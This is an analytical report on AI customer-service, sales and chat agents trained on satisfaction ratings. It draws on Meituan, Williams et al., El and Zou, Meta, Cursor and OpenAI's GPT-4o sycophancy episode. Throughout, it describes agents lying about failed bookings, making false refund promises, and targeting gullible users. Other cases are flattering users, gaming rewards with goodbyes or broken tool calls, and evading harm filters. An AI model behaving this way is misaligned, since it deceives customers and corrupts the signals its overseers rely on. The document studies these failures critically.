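Suppose the software can send a courier to arrive when the food should be ready, or ten minutes earlier in case the kitchen finishes ahead of schedule. On average, the first option gives a delivery time of 40 minutes and an excess courier time of 5 minutes. The second gives 37 and 15. If the weight on delivery time is 1 and the weight on courier time is β, the rewards are

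on time: −(40 + 5β)

early: −(37 + 15β)

Sending the courier early earns more reward whenever β is below 0.3. At β = 0, the software would make couriers wait an extra ten minutes to save customers three minutes, or even a few seconds. A reward based on customers' star ratings would have the same effect as β = 0, unless the waiting made couriers rude or late enough for customers to notice.

How couriers are paid also affects who bears the cost of waiting. A courier on a fixed fee per order earns nothing extra for waiting. DoorDash also has an "Earn by Time" mode that pays for active time, so a company using it would pay for some of the waiting itself.

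Deadlines can shift burdens onto couriers in a similar way. In pilot cities, DoorDash measures how often couriers finish by the arrival time that the app showed when they accepted the order, and repeated lateness can lead to deactivation. Suppose a platform's software shows the customer a 60-minute estimate and the courier a 40-minute one. A delivery that takes 45 minutes pleases the customer but counts as late for the courier, who may run a red light next time to avoid being late again.

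A support agent trained to maximise customers' ratings could also shift the blame to couriers. It might tell the customer with the missing dessert that the courier must have left it behind. The customer then has an explanation and someone else to be angry with, and so gives the chat five stars but the courier only one. These are predictions based on how training works, not documented cases. A platform could look for this behaviour by checking whether couriers' ratings fall after customers talk to the agent, and whether the restaurant packed the dessert.

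## Service and sales agents trained on simulated customers

A support agent that learns by trial and error needs thousands of conversations, and many of its early attempts will be bad. To spare real customers, developers can use a user simulator, a language model that plays the customer and gives the rating. Meituan trained a complaints agent this way. Other researchers have used simulators to test whether agents rewarded for ratings learn to deceive customers, and in some experiments they did.

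### How Meituan trained its complaints agent

Gao and colleagues built an agent that handles complaints about late, damaged, missing or incorrect orders. It can talk to the customer and issue one voucher per conversation, but it can't refund money, replace a meal or arrange a callback.

A language model turned past support conversations into 43 profiles for the simulated customers. These describe how much a person says, how readily they give information, how they handle conflict and how easily they get upset. Each customer also has a demand. Some insist on a full refund, some would prefer a refund but will negotiate, some will take any compensation, and some just want the company to acknowledge the problem. The agent sees neither the profile nor the demand.

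After each of the agent's messages, the simulator replies as the customer, gives a satisfaction rating and decides whether to carry on. The rating at the end of the conversation is one part of the agent's reward. Another part comes from a second language model, the judge, which gives each message 0, 0.5 or 1 on several principles. These include whether the message suits the customer's temperament, comes at the right stage of the conversation and follows the company's rules on compensation. The last part is a penalty for vouchers:

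reward = final satisfaction + message quality − λ × voucher

Here "voucher" is 1 if the agent issues one and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is the size of the penalty. The agent has four conversations with each simulated customer, and training makes it more likely to send the kinds of messages that earned above-average rewards.

Meituan wanted vouchers in no more than 30% of conversations. Nobody knew in advance how large a penalty this would take, so the software adjusts λ during training:

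new λ = old λ + K₁e + K₂(sum of all e so far) + K₃(change in e)

where e is the current voucher rate minus the target, and the three constants set how strongly the penalty reacts. It works a bit like cruise control in a car. The first term responds to the current overspend, the second to overspending that persists, and the third to how fast things are changing. λ starts at zero and can't become negative. In one training run, the agent gave out many vouchers at first, λ shot up, and the voucher rate fell and then settled at about 28%. With a stricter target of 20%, λ had to rise sharply a second time when the agent began to issue more vouchers again.

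### Higher ratings with fewer vouchers

Gao and colleagues tested several versions of the agent on simulated customers, most of whom insisted on a full refund. These are the results for the smaller of their two models, which has 7 billion parameters:

| Version of the agent | Average satisfaction (1 to 5) | Conversations with a voucher |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.13 | 77.5% |
| Trained to imitate good conversations | 2.00 | 41.7% |
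| Reinforcement learning, no voucher penalty | 2.60 | 38.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, fixed penalty | 2.52 | 24.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, adjusting penalty | 2.74 | 30.8% |

The version of this agent with the adjusting penalty achieved higher satisfaction than the version without a penalty, and it issued fewer vouchers. Yet Gao and colleagues describe the version without a penalty as maximising satisfaction by giving out too much compensation. That is close to the obvious way for the agent to game its score, which would be to buy good ratings with the company's money.

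Vouchers didn't seem to help much with either harder or easier customers. LongCat-Flash, a large general-purpose model from Meituan, gave vouchers in 93.3% of conversations in both the harder test and an easier one, but its satisfaction scores were only 2.18 and 2.32, respectively. Customers who insist on a refund may not care much about a voucher, but this can't be the whole explanation because the score was also low with easier customers.

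Even without the penalty, the agent was still trained for more than satisfaction. The judge gave it a zero for compliance with company rules when it offered a voucher before finding out what had happened. This may be why voucher use still fell by half, from 77.5% to 38.8%. The experiment therefore can't show how much an agent would spend if ratings were all that mattered.

The difference between 2.60 and 2.74 could also be partly noise. Each test used 80 simulated customers, and the best version's score had a standard deviation of 0.10 across repeated tests. Those repeats don't measure how much retraining the agent from scratch would change the results. It is safer to conclude that extra vouchers brought no visible benefit than that the penalty improved satisfaction.

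The larger change is from 2.13 before training to 2.74 after it. The agent can only talk and give vouchers, and it gave far fewer vouchers after training, so the improvement must have come from how it talked to customers. Some of this was probably better service. The trained agent followed the required format in every conversation, up from 53% before training, and better questions and clearer answers also help customers. But some of the improvement may just have come from a more soothing manner.

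The penalty could also affect who gets compensation. Suppose the penalty per voucher, λ, is 0.3 and two customers are missing the same dessert. A voucher would raise one customer's final rating by 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other's by 0.1. All else equal, the agent gets a higher reward by giving a voucher only to the first customer. The second may simply be polite and would have given a decent rating anyway. A budget limit controls how many vouchers the agent issues, but a reward based on ratings encourages it to give them to the customers whose ratings would rise most.

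The judge's rules partly counteract this by requiring evidence before compensation. But they also call for treating customers differently according to temperament. If a highly cooperative customer isn't at fault, the agent should offer compensation without being asked, to build loyalty. With a highly uncooperative customer, the agent should try to end the conflict quickly once it has established that the customer isn't at fault.

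### What protects everyone except the accountant

The voucher penalty protects Meituan's budget, while the agent's instructions and the judge are meant to keep the agent honest. The instructions forbid it to invent facts or promise things it can't deliver, and the judge is supposed to give any message that does either zero for general quality. However, the same instructions tell the agent to deliberately mislead customers by acting as a human member of staff and never revealing that it is an AI. In the tests, up to 4 of the 28 points for communication depend on hiding this.

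The safeguards also miss some promises that the agent can't keep. In a conversation that Gao and colleagues present as a success, a customer complains about dry puttu, a steamed rice dish, and a strange-tasting egg curry, refuses to send photos, and demands a refund. The agent can't give refunds, but it says it will start the refund process immediately. A separate model that scored the finished conversation was supposed to deduct a point for such promises, but it gave the agent 12 out of 12 for logic. Gao and colleagues also praise the agent for following company policy.

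In this case, the false promise earned only 2 out of 5 from the simulated customer. In another example, the judge scored a promised refund zero on every principle, so the training does penalise some false promises. But when customers will accept only a refund, an agent that can't provide one has a strong incentive to promise it anyway, because that may be the only way to satisfy them before the chat ends.

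Restaurants and couriers have even less protection. In another conversation, a customer receives a cold crêpe, sends a photo and says they opened the package ten minutes after delivery. The agent says it will report the problem to the restaurant and offers a small voucher. Gao and colleagues write that the agent correctly traced the fault to the restaurant and ruled out a delivery delay.

It had done neither. The ten minutes cover only the time the crêpe sat at the customer's home, not the time it spent in the courier's bag, so the restaurant could have handed it over hot. Even so, the customer rated the conversation 4 out of 5 and the agent got 11 out of 12 for logic. If a platform counted such reports against restaurants, as DoorDash does with missing items, this one could harm a restaurant that had done nothing wrong.

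Under the judge's rules, the agent shouldn't admit fault on behalf of the platform or the restaurant without conclusive evidence, but there is no such rule for couriers. The reward formula doesn't measure whether the agent blamed the right party.

### What Meituan reports about WOWService

Gao and colleagues tested the complaints agent only in simulation. Meituan also has a support system, WOWService, that serves real customers in its app. The company's description of WOWService suggests more attention to whether the answers are right.

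In one stage of training, Meituan picks good conversations for the model to imitate. Simulated users, or people acting as users, judge whether the customer would be satisfied, but Meituan discards any conversation with a wrong solution, however satisfied the customer seems. In one stage of reinforcement learning, the reward covers the solution's correctness, the use of the right company information, the quality of the wording and the length of the reasoning, but not a satisfaction rating.

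Meituan says that User Satisfaction Metric 1, where lower is better, fell from 52.9% to 25.4%, and that User Satisfaction Metric 2 rose from 27.2% to 52.7%. It doesn't define either metric, so an outsider can't tell what got better.

Its results on known failures are easier to interpret. After further training, the model avoided inventing information in 97.5% of the test cases where this had been a problem, up from 85%. In cases where it had failed to offer compensation that the customer was due, it offered it 29.6% of the time, up from 27.8%. These cases were selected from past mistakes, so they don't show how often customers miss out. But they suggest that an agent can become much more truthful without becoming much better at offering customers the compensation they are due.

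Meituan also trained a model to make telephone support warmer and more personal while keeping the proposed solution the same. In a comparison of more than 13,000 cases in each group, the recorded resolution rate rose from 46.6% to 52.0%. Customers may have followed the advice more often because they understood it better, or the kinder tone may have made them more willing to accept that the matter was closed. Meituan could find out which by checking whether those customers contacted support again about the same order.

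### A booking assistant that hid its failures

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (November 2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues gave the first full demonstration of an agent learning to deceive customers for good ratings in a service task. They trained a chatbot to help people make bookings, such as flights. The chatbot's booking tool returned an error, and the simulated customer could see only what the chatbot said about the tool.

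The chatbot started as the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, a language model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Another copy of the same model simulated the customer and provided the feedback. The software collected conversations, trained the chatbot to make highly rated ones more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, and repeated the process with the updated chatbot.

Simulated customers tended to give bad feedback when the chatbot admitted that the booking had failed. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot learned to avoid admitting failure. It often said that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk the customer out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. At other times it asked for more details, as if it had never tried to book.

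Like the hypothetical support agent that lied about the missing dessert, the chatbot was hacking its reward, because customers disliked bad news and couldn't check what they were told. Williams and colleagues also found problematic behaviour in Gemma 2 models trained on user feedback, including one with 27 billion parameters, so the problem isn't limited to one small model.

### Deceiving only the customers who fall for it

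In the booking task, the AI could exploit every customer's feedback in the same way. Williams and colleagues also tested what would happen if only a few people gave exploitable feedback, using a setting that resembled therapy. Simulated users told the chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Most users gave better feedback for sensible advice, but a minority, whose descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, gave better feedback for encouragement.

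Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise its members and encourage them while still advising everyone else properly, because treating the two groups differently earned the most reward. It did so even when the descriptions didn't reveal that these users were gullible.

Williams and colleagues didn't test this kind of targeting in the booking task, so it's uncertain how well the result would apply to customer service. But a delivery platform's agent might have plenty of information for targeting, such as a customer's past complaints and whether they usually follow up on a missing refund. If an agent deceived 2% of customers, a manager who read 100 randomly chosen chats would have about a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of seeing no deception. Even if the manager found one or two cases, they would probably look like isolated mistakes.

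### Safeguards that failed or backfired

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent these behaviours by adding examples of safe conversation to the training data. This didn't help much, even when the examples made up 75% of it. In the therapy setting, the added examples improved the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests without removing the harmful behaviour, so a company relying on those tests might have been falsely reassured.

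The researchers also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, review the conversations and remove the harmful ones before training. They tried four versions of this filter. One had a general instruction to look for harm, one had a list of principles, one scored harm on a five-point scale, and one used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. The filters often reduced the harm, but none was clearly the best.

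In the booking task, filtering stopped the chatbot from learning to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to steer customers away from booking instead. Williams and colleagues consider this harder to detect. I think most managers would agree, because a chatbot that mentions the weather looks helpful.

A support agent could do something similar by asking whether the customer is sure the dessert isn't at the bottom of the bag. The filter removed one way of hiding the error, but the customer still gave worse feedback when told about it.

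In the therapy setting and in another where users asked about politics, the filter detected most of the harmful conversations. The chatbot still became harmful because it learned from borderline conversations that the filter let through.

Standard tests for toxic language and for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) often showed little or no change after training, and none when only 2% of users were exploitable. Asking the chatbot to write out its reasoning before answering almost never stopped the harmful behaviour. In the therapy setting, it usually wrote that encouraging the user was for the user's own good.

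An important limitation of these experiments is that Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that determined how simulated users gave feedback. They argue that the feedback only needs to be realistic for a small minority of users, since the chatbot can learn to identify them. The argument is reasonable for the therapy setting. The booking task depends less on it, because real customers also dislike failed bookings and can't see the software behind the chat.

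### Sales pitches that win more customers

In later work on sales, *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to write one-paragraph pitches for electronics on Amazon. They instructed the models to stay true to the product description. Each model wrote two pitches for a product, and 20 simulated customers chose between them. One training method taught the model to imitate the pitch most customers preferred. The other also taught it to predict the customers' comments on both pitches.

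El and Zou then compared the trained and untrained models on 1,024 new products. Simulated customers chose between their pitches, and GPT-4o checked each pitch for unfair or deceptive selling.

| Model and training | Contests won against the untrained model | Deceptive pitches before training | Deceptive pitches after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, preferred pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
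| Qwen, pitches and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, preferred pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |

One product was a case for a Garmin watch. The untrained model's pitch didn't mention the material. After training on preferred pitches, the model advertised the case's "high-quality materials". After training on comments as well, it described the case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone.

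El and Zou summarise the sales results as a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. "Sales" here means winning a choice between two pitches, not selling more products. Both figures are for Llama, but they come from different training methods. One method gained 6.3 percentage points in these contests and raised deception by 5.7%, while the other gained 5.9 points and raised deception by 14.0%.

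The 14.0% is also a relative increase, from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more deceptive pitches in every thousand. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and in two checks the trained and untrained models both scored 2.54%. The whole difference came from the remaining check. Qwen's deception rate rose more, but it won almost no extra customers, so its results don't show that deception helped it sell.

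El and Zou found stronger evidence with a second set of simulated customers, described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. With these customers, Llama trained on pitches and comments won 57.1% of contests, and the share of its pitches that were deceptive rose from 2.44% to 3.58%. Every check of the trained model found more deception than any check of the untrained one. Deception also rose on average in all eight combinations of model, training method and audience. These results are fairly convincing evidence that the training increased deception, but the increase was small and its exact size is uncertain.

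El and Zou also asked real people to choose between pitches from the trained and untrained Llama models. The 38 participants who passed the attention checks made 925 choices and preferred the trained model's pitch 56.2% of the time, close to the 55.9% in simulation. The statistical test treated all 925 choices as independent, but each person made about 24 of them and there were only 49 pairs of pitches, so the result is probably less certain than the test suggests. The participants also didn't buy anything, so they couldn't discover that a case described as silicone was made of something else.

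In *Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment*, the online education company DeepLearning.AI calls the use of a few AI personas to represent large audiences a significant limitation. The criticism is more persuasive because it is hard to know what El and Zou's two example personas would look for in a product such as a watch case. One is Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, who wants to get home to her aunt and uncle, and the other is a bitter actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*.

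### What simulated customers can and can't show

A simulator is useful for testing whether a training method will exploit a particular weakness. Williams and colleagues had set up the booking error themselves, so they knew that every booking had failed. With real customers, a company would have to investigate each case to find out whether the chatbot had told the truth. Researchers can also change one detail about a simulated customer and repeat the conversation, which they can't do with a real customer.

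How often deception would happen in practice depends on how closely the simulator resembles real customers. El and Zou's comparison with real people is encouraging, but choosing between two paragraphs is a much simpler task than complaining about a delivered meal. El and Zou also note that real people know things that aren't in the pitch and may punish a seller for making things up.

Real customers also find out later what happened. Suppose an agent that can't give refunds gets two stars for saying so. If it falsely promises a refund, customers who rate immediately give it four stars, while those who wait until the money fails to arrive give it one. If a share w of customers wait, the false promise earns an average of

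4(1 − w) + 1w = 4 − 3w

This is more than two stars if fewer than two-thirds of customers wait. In Meituan's simulation nobody waits, because each simulated customer gives a final rating when the conversation ends and is not simulated after that. Real customers may also rate straight away, but they can complain later or stop using the app, and the company can learn from that.

Simulated customers always leave a rating, whereas Hui and colleagues estimated that eBay buyers rarely left one after a bad experience. A simulator could therefore help a company measure dissatisfaction more completely than its real ratings do, if the simulated dissatisfaction is realistic.

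Gao and colleagues used one language model to play the customers in training and a different one, DeepSeek-V3.2, in testing, so the agent's higher scores weren't just a result of learning the first model's quirks. But both models worked from the same kinds of profile. During training, the model that played the customer also judged the agent's messages, so a false statement that went undetected in the first role might well go undetected in the second. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that real conversations may contain situations their simulator doesn't capture, and that AI judges can be biased.

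Meituan could test the simulator by having it predict customers' ratings from past conversations and comparing the predictions with the ratings those customers gave. It would need to check separately whether the promised vouchers arrived and whether the agent had blamed the right party, because a simulator that perfectly predicted customers' ratings would also reproduce their mistakes.

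## Assistants trained on real users' reactions

A company can avoid the errors of a user simulator by training its assistant on real users' reactions. Meta, OpenAI and Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, have done this and described what went wrong. Their assistants chat, play characters or write code, and none handles delivery complaints. But delivery companies rarely disclose how they reward their AI support agents, so these are the closest public accounts of training on live satisfaction signals. The companies wrote the accounts themselves and chose what to publish.

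### Training a chatbot on hearts

People who use the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold one of its messages and leave a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) describes how Meta turned these hearts into a reward. Users left hearts on only about 0.1% of messages, but those whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. For thumbs-up, the same difference went with 5% higher odds. This is only a correlation, and people who already like a chatbot may both leave hearts and come back.

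Meta trained a reward model on a million conversations, 100,000 of which had received a heart. Hearts are much rarer in normal use, but the model needed enough examples to learn from. It estimates the chance that a reply will get a heart, based on the conversation so far. Given one reply with a heart and one without, it scored the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average score closely tracked changes in how many hearts users left. But it was poor at telling true statements from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because users rarely reward a chatbot for refusing.

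Meta then trained three versions of the chatbot. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, as scored by reward models trained on data from expert annotators. The weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each reward model scored replies to its own set of prompts, so a reply could earn a high heart score without being helpful.

Real users tried all three versions, with at least a million prompts for each. The helpfulness and safety figures come from separate tests.

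| | No weight on hearts | Moderate (0.1) | Aggressive (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase means about 1,280 hearts per million prompts instead of 1,000. The 9.7% increase is less certain, with a margin of error from about 1% to 19%. That range was calculated as if every prompt were independent, even though one user can leave many hearts.

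Han and colleagues describe the drop in helpfulness as 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. But the score has no natural zero, so these percentages are hard to interpret. In this kind of reward model, the difference d between two replies' scores predicts how often annotators would prefer the better one:

1 / (1 + e^(−d))

The aggressive version's average was 0.25 lower, which means annotators would prefer the original chatbot's reply about 56 times in 100, where 50 would mean no difference. That is a real loss of quality, though a smaller one than a 16% fall may suggest.

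### A chatbot that kept saying goodbye

The aggressive version overused closings such as "Bye! Sending Love!". When one user typed gibberish several times, it replied with a goodbye each time. People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as an average message to receive one. The goodbye usually came at the end of a conversation that had already gone well, but the reward model credited the goodbye itself with the heart.

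Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. One of Han and colleagues' examples suggests that the moderate version showed some reward hacking, although they say none was visible. In that example, a user greets the chatbot, and the moderate version replies that it was nice chatting and wishes them a wonderful day.

The goodbyes probably explain little of the increase in hearts. If a message with "bye" earns twice the average number, then raising the share of such messages from 0.72% to 2.8% adds only about

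(2.8% − 0.72%) × (2 − 1) ≈ 2%

to the total, out of a 28% rise. Most of the rest may have come from a more cheerful tone, which was the most visible change. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Some of those users may have wanted a warmer companion, in which case the service did improve for them. The study doesn't report whether users of the new versions were more likely to come back, so it can't separate this from empty friendliness. Banning the word "bye" would have removed the obvious symptom and left that question open.

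As a remedy, Meta compared several weights and chose a lower one. Han and colleagues also suggested rewarding predicted hearts only when a reply scores well for helpfulness, but left this for later work.

### Why Meta rejected thumbs-up as a direct reward

A second Meta team, working on AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, decided against using such reactions as a direct reward. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the underlying model. The team's main reward came from a model that predicted trained annotators' preferences. They also built models to predict users' behaviour, such as whether they would leave a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes.

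These predictions were unsuitable as direct rewards partly because of when people react. Users often give a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to the clarifying question before it, so a model trained on thumbs-ups favours long answers over questions. Users also tend to react at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, which is how the other chatbot learned to say goodbye.

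The predictions could also be accurate without reflecting the quality of the reply. The ratio of positive to negative reactions varied a lot between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could predict a thumbs-up from the topic. It could also rely on how pleased the user had been earlier in the conversation.

Suppose a customer ordered two desserts and tells a support agent that one is missing. The agent should ask which one. Few customers would give that question a thumbs-up, but many would give one to the message confirming a refund. If the platform rewards each message separately for how likely it is to get a thumbs-up, the agent may learn to skip the question and refund whichever dessert it guesses is missing.

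Nie and colleagues instead used the predictions as extra scores when choosing good replies for the model to imitate. Users' reactions still influenced the model, but the reinforcement learning no longer directly optimised for them.

### The failure of version 12

Before releasing a version, the team estimated its win rate, how often a reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's on the same prompts. A rate of 50% means no predicted improvement, and successful versions usually scored between 50% and 65%. Version 12's win rate was 70.7% with the reward model for user traffic, but only 43.7% with the one for internal traffic.

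Version 12 had an unusually high predicted score but the most clearly disappointing results with real users. In a week-long live test, engagement depth, the average amount of use among people who used the characters at all, fell by 2.9%, whereas the previous version had raised it by 18.2%. Engagement breadth, which measures how regularly people used the characters, rose by just 0.05%.

Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the model towards replies that the reward model overrated. Annotators' preferences supplied the main reward, so this is clearer evidence of what can happen when a company optimises hard for any learned prediction of what people like than of what happens when it trains on thumbs-up alone.

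The team now aims for a win rate of about 60% and treats 65% as the limit. The next three versions stayed within that limit, and engagement improved again. One failure among eight public releases is not much evidence for an exact limit, but a sudden jump or a disagreement between reward models is a sensible reason to investigate.

Emoji use also spiked in versions 11 and 12. Emojis alone probably don't explain the failure, since version 11 did very well, but they were hard to control. In one experiment, the team removed all emojis from the reward model's input so that they could no longer raise a reply's score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chat model copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation. Correcting a reward therefore doesn't always remove a habit that the reward seems to have caused.

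The live test could show that people were using the characters less, but it couldn't show whether more use was good for them. Someone who spends an extra hour with an AI character may enjoy it, or may regret the lost sleep the next day.

### Code that users accept or keep

Cursor's first live training used a more direct reaction than a heart. Its Tab model suggests the next edit to a programmer's code, and the programmer can accept or ignore it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns on average

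0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when it has more than a 25% chance of acceptance. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01, users accepted about as many suggestions as before but had to ignore far fewer. This looks like a real improvement if the accepted suggestions were just as useful.

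According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally optimised its Copilot coding assistant for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It began also measuring how many suggested characters users accepted and kept. An early attempt at reinforcement learning instead produced long suggestions padded with comments, so GitHub penalised unnecessary comments.

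In 2026 Cursor applied live training to Composer, an agent that can edit files and run commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor releases a version, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model, checks it against standard tests and releases the updated version.

To read a file or run a command, Composer has to make a tool call, a request in a format that the software can carry out. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls, and Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of success. Trying earns an average of

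0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6

A broken call scores 0, which is better than the −0.6 for trying. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as bad examples. If a broken call also scores −1, trying is again the better choice.

Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking and start editing. The rate of edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward. Cursor's reward had encouraged too many clarifying questions, unlike Meta's hearts and thumbs, which had discouraged them. Neither reflected whether the request needed one.

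Cursor also reported gains from live training. In an A/B test, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delays fell by 10.3%. The company didn't publish margins of error. Even so, an edit that stays in the code is stronger evidence of value than a friendly reaction, because the programmer has had a chance to run the code and remove it.

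Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in live training than in a simulator, because real users have work to finish and are less forgiving. This is plausible for code that visibly fails. But their argument depends on the reward capturing what users want, and the broken tool calls exploited a rule about which examples counted. Dissatisfied users couldn't correct that through the reward while the company was discarding their examples.

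### The flattering update to ChatGPT

OpenAI's failure reached far more people. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April to reduce the problem and began restoring the previous version the next day.

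According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, fresher data, and the use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes weakened its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs data probably amplified the shift.

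Each change had looked beneficial individually. A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward gives a frank reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' reactions give them 0.5 and 0.9. With a share w of the total weight on reactions, the frank reply scores higher as long as

0.3(1 − w) > 0.4w

which means that w must be below about 43%. If one change raises w from zero to 25% and another would raise it to 20%, either is safe alone. Together they could bring it to 45%, and training would start to favour flattery. These numbers are invented, but they show why testing each change separately might not be enough.

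OpenAI's tests before the release missed the problem partly because none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. The standard evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results than to the testers' impressions and released the new version.

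It has since promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good. Experts told Fortune (2025) that the problem affected the whole industry and had no easy fix.

Feedback on a different company's assistant also suggests that a thumbs-up can reward the wrong behaviour. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026) looked for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could distort someone's beliefs or values, or lead them to act against those values. In some, Claude confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting them. In others, it wrote romantic messages that the user seemed to send word for word. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this kind received a thumbs-up more often than average. This doesn't prove that the distortion caused the higher ratings, because people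 may rate emotional conversations more generously.

### Would rewarding loyalty have worked better?

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. An experiment at Slingshot AI, which makes a mental-health chatbot called Ash, suggests that this is harder than it sounds.

In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict how users would react to a reply, including whether they would agree, complain, gain an insight or return another day. In simulated conversations, the researchers used different combinations of these predictions to choose the best of four possible replies. A separate model then estimated whether the user would come back.

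| What the choice of reply rewarded | Change in predicted chance of return | Change in how often users agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted return alone | +0.78 points | +0.11 points |
| User's agreement alone | +1.47 points | +8.59 points |
| A mix of 26 signals | +1.54 points | +1.25 points |

Training the assistant directly to make users return increased return the least, because users return rarely and much later, and the predictions hardly differed between replies. Rewarding agreement worked almost as well as the mix, but users wrote shorter messages and revealed less about their distress. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as sycophancy. A company that looked only at predicted loyalty could barely have distinguished the assistant rewarded for agreement from the more balanced version.

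Slingshot then trained a model on the mix and gave it to about 6,700 users for three weeks, while a similar number used the old one. The share who returned after a week rose by 2.60 percentage points, and users also expressed more insight and positive feeling. The company didn't try the agreement-only version on real users because of the risk to vulnerable people, so the comparison between that version and the mixed one depends on simulation. Higher retention doesn't show that anyone's mental health improved.

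### What the four cases have in common

| System | Signal | Exploit | How the company noticed | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | Hearts | Cheerful, premature goodbyes | Staff read replies and counted "bye" | Lower weight on hearts |
| CharacterFlywheel, version 12 | Mainly annotators' preferences | Replies that the reward model overrated | Reward models disagreed and live engagement fell | Limit on predicted win rate |
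| Cursor's Composer | Users' responses and the agent's edits | Broken tool calls and needless questions | Monitoring caught the drop in edits | Penalty for broken calls and a revised reward |
| GPT-4o | Thumbs, added to other rewards | Flattery and agreement | Feedback and monitoring after release | Withdrawal and new tests for sycophancy |

The live tests of the hearts chatbot and GPT-4o relied at least partly on the same kind of reaction that training had rewarded, so a model that had learned to attract hearts or thumbs was likely to do well in them. Version 12 failed its test because Meta had trained it mainly on annotators' preferences but measured how much people used the characters.

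Even a sensible measure of success can favour the worse assistant in a live test. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an example in which 100 people ask each of two assistants for a routine email. Both write a usable one 90% of the time, but the better assistant more often writes an excellent one, which encourages people to trust it with something difficult, such as raising a concern about their team. In the second round, the better assistant gets 80 difficult requests and 10 routine ones, while the other gets 10 difficult and 80 routine.

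The better assistant succeeds on 70% of the difficult requests and the other on only 30%. But their overall success rates in the second round are

better assistant: (10 × 0.9 + 80 × 0.7) / 90 ≈ 72%

other assistant: (80 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.3) / 90 ≈ 83%

An A/B test would favour the worse assistant because that assistant had discouraged people from asking for anything hard. Li points out that training on such a measure could reward a model for steering users towards easier requests. Composer's evasive questions similarly reduced the number of risky edits it had to make.

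### Which weaknesses a delivery agent would share

A delivery company's support agent would have several of the same opportunities. It usually gets its rating when the chat closes, so it might learn to close chats early with warm wishes. Customers may dislike being asked for a photo or an order number, even when the agent needs one to find out what happened. The agent could also flatter an angry customer by agreeing that the courier was careless.

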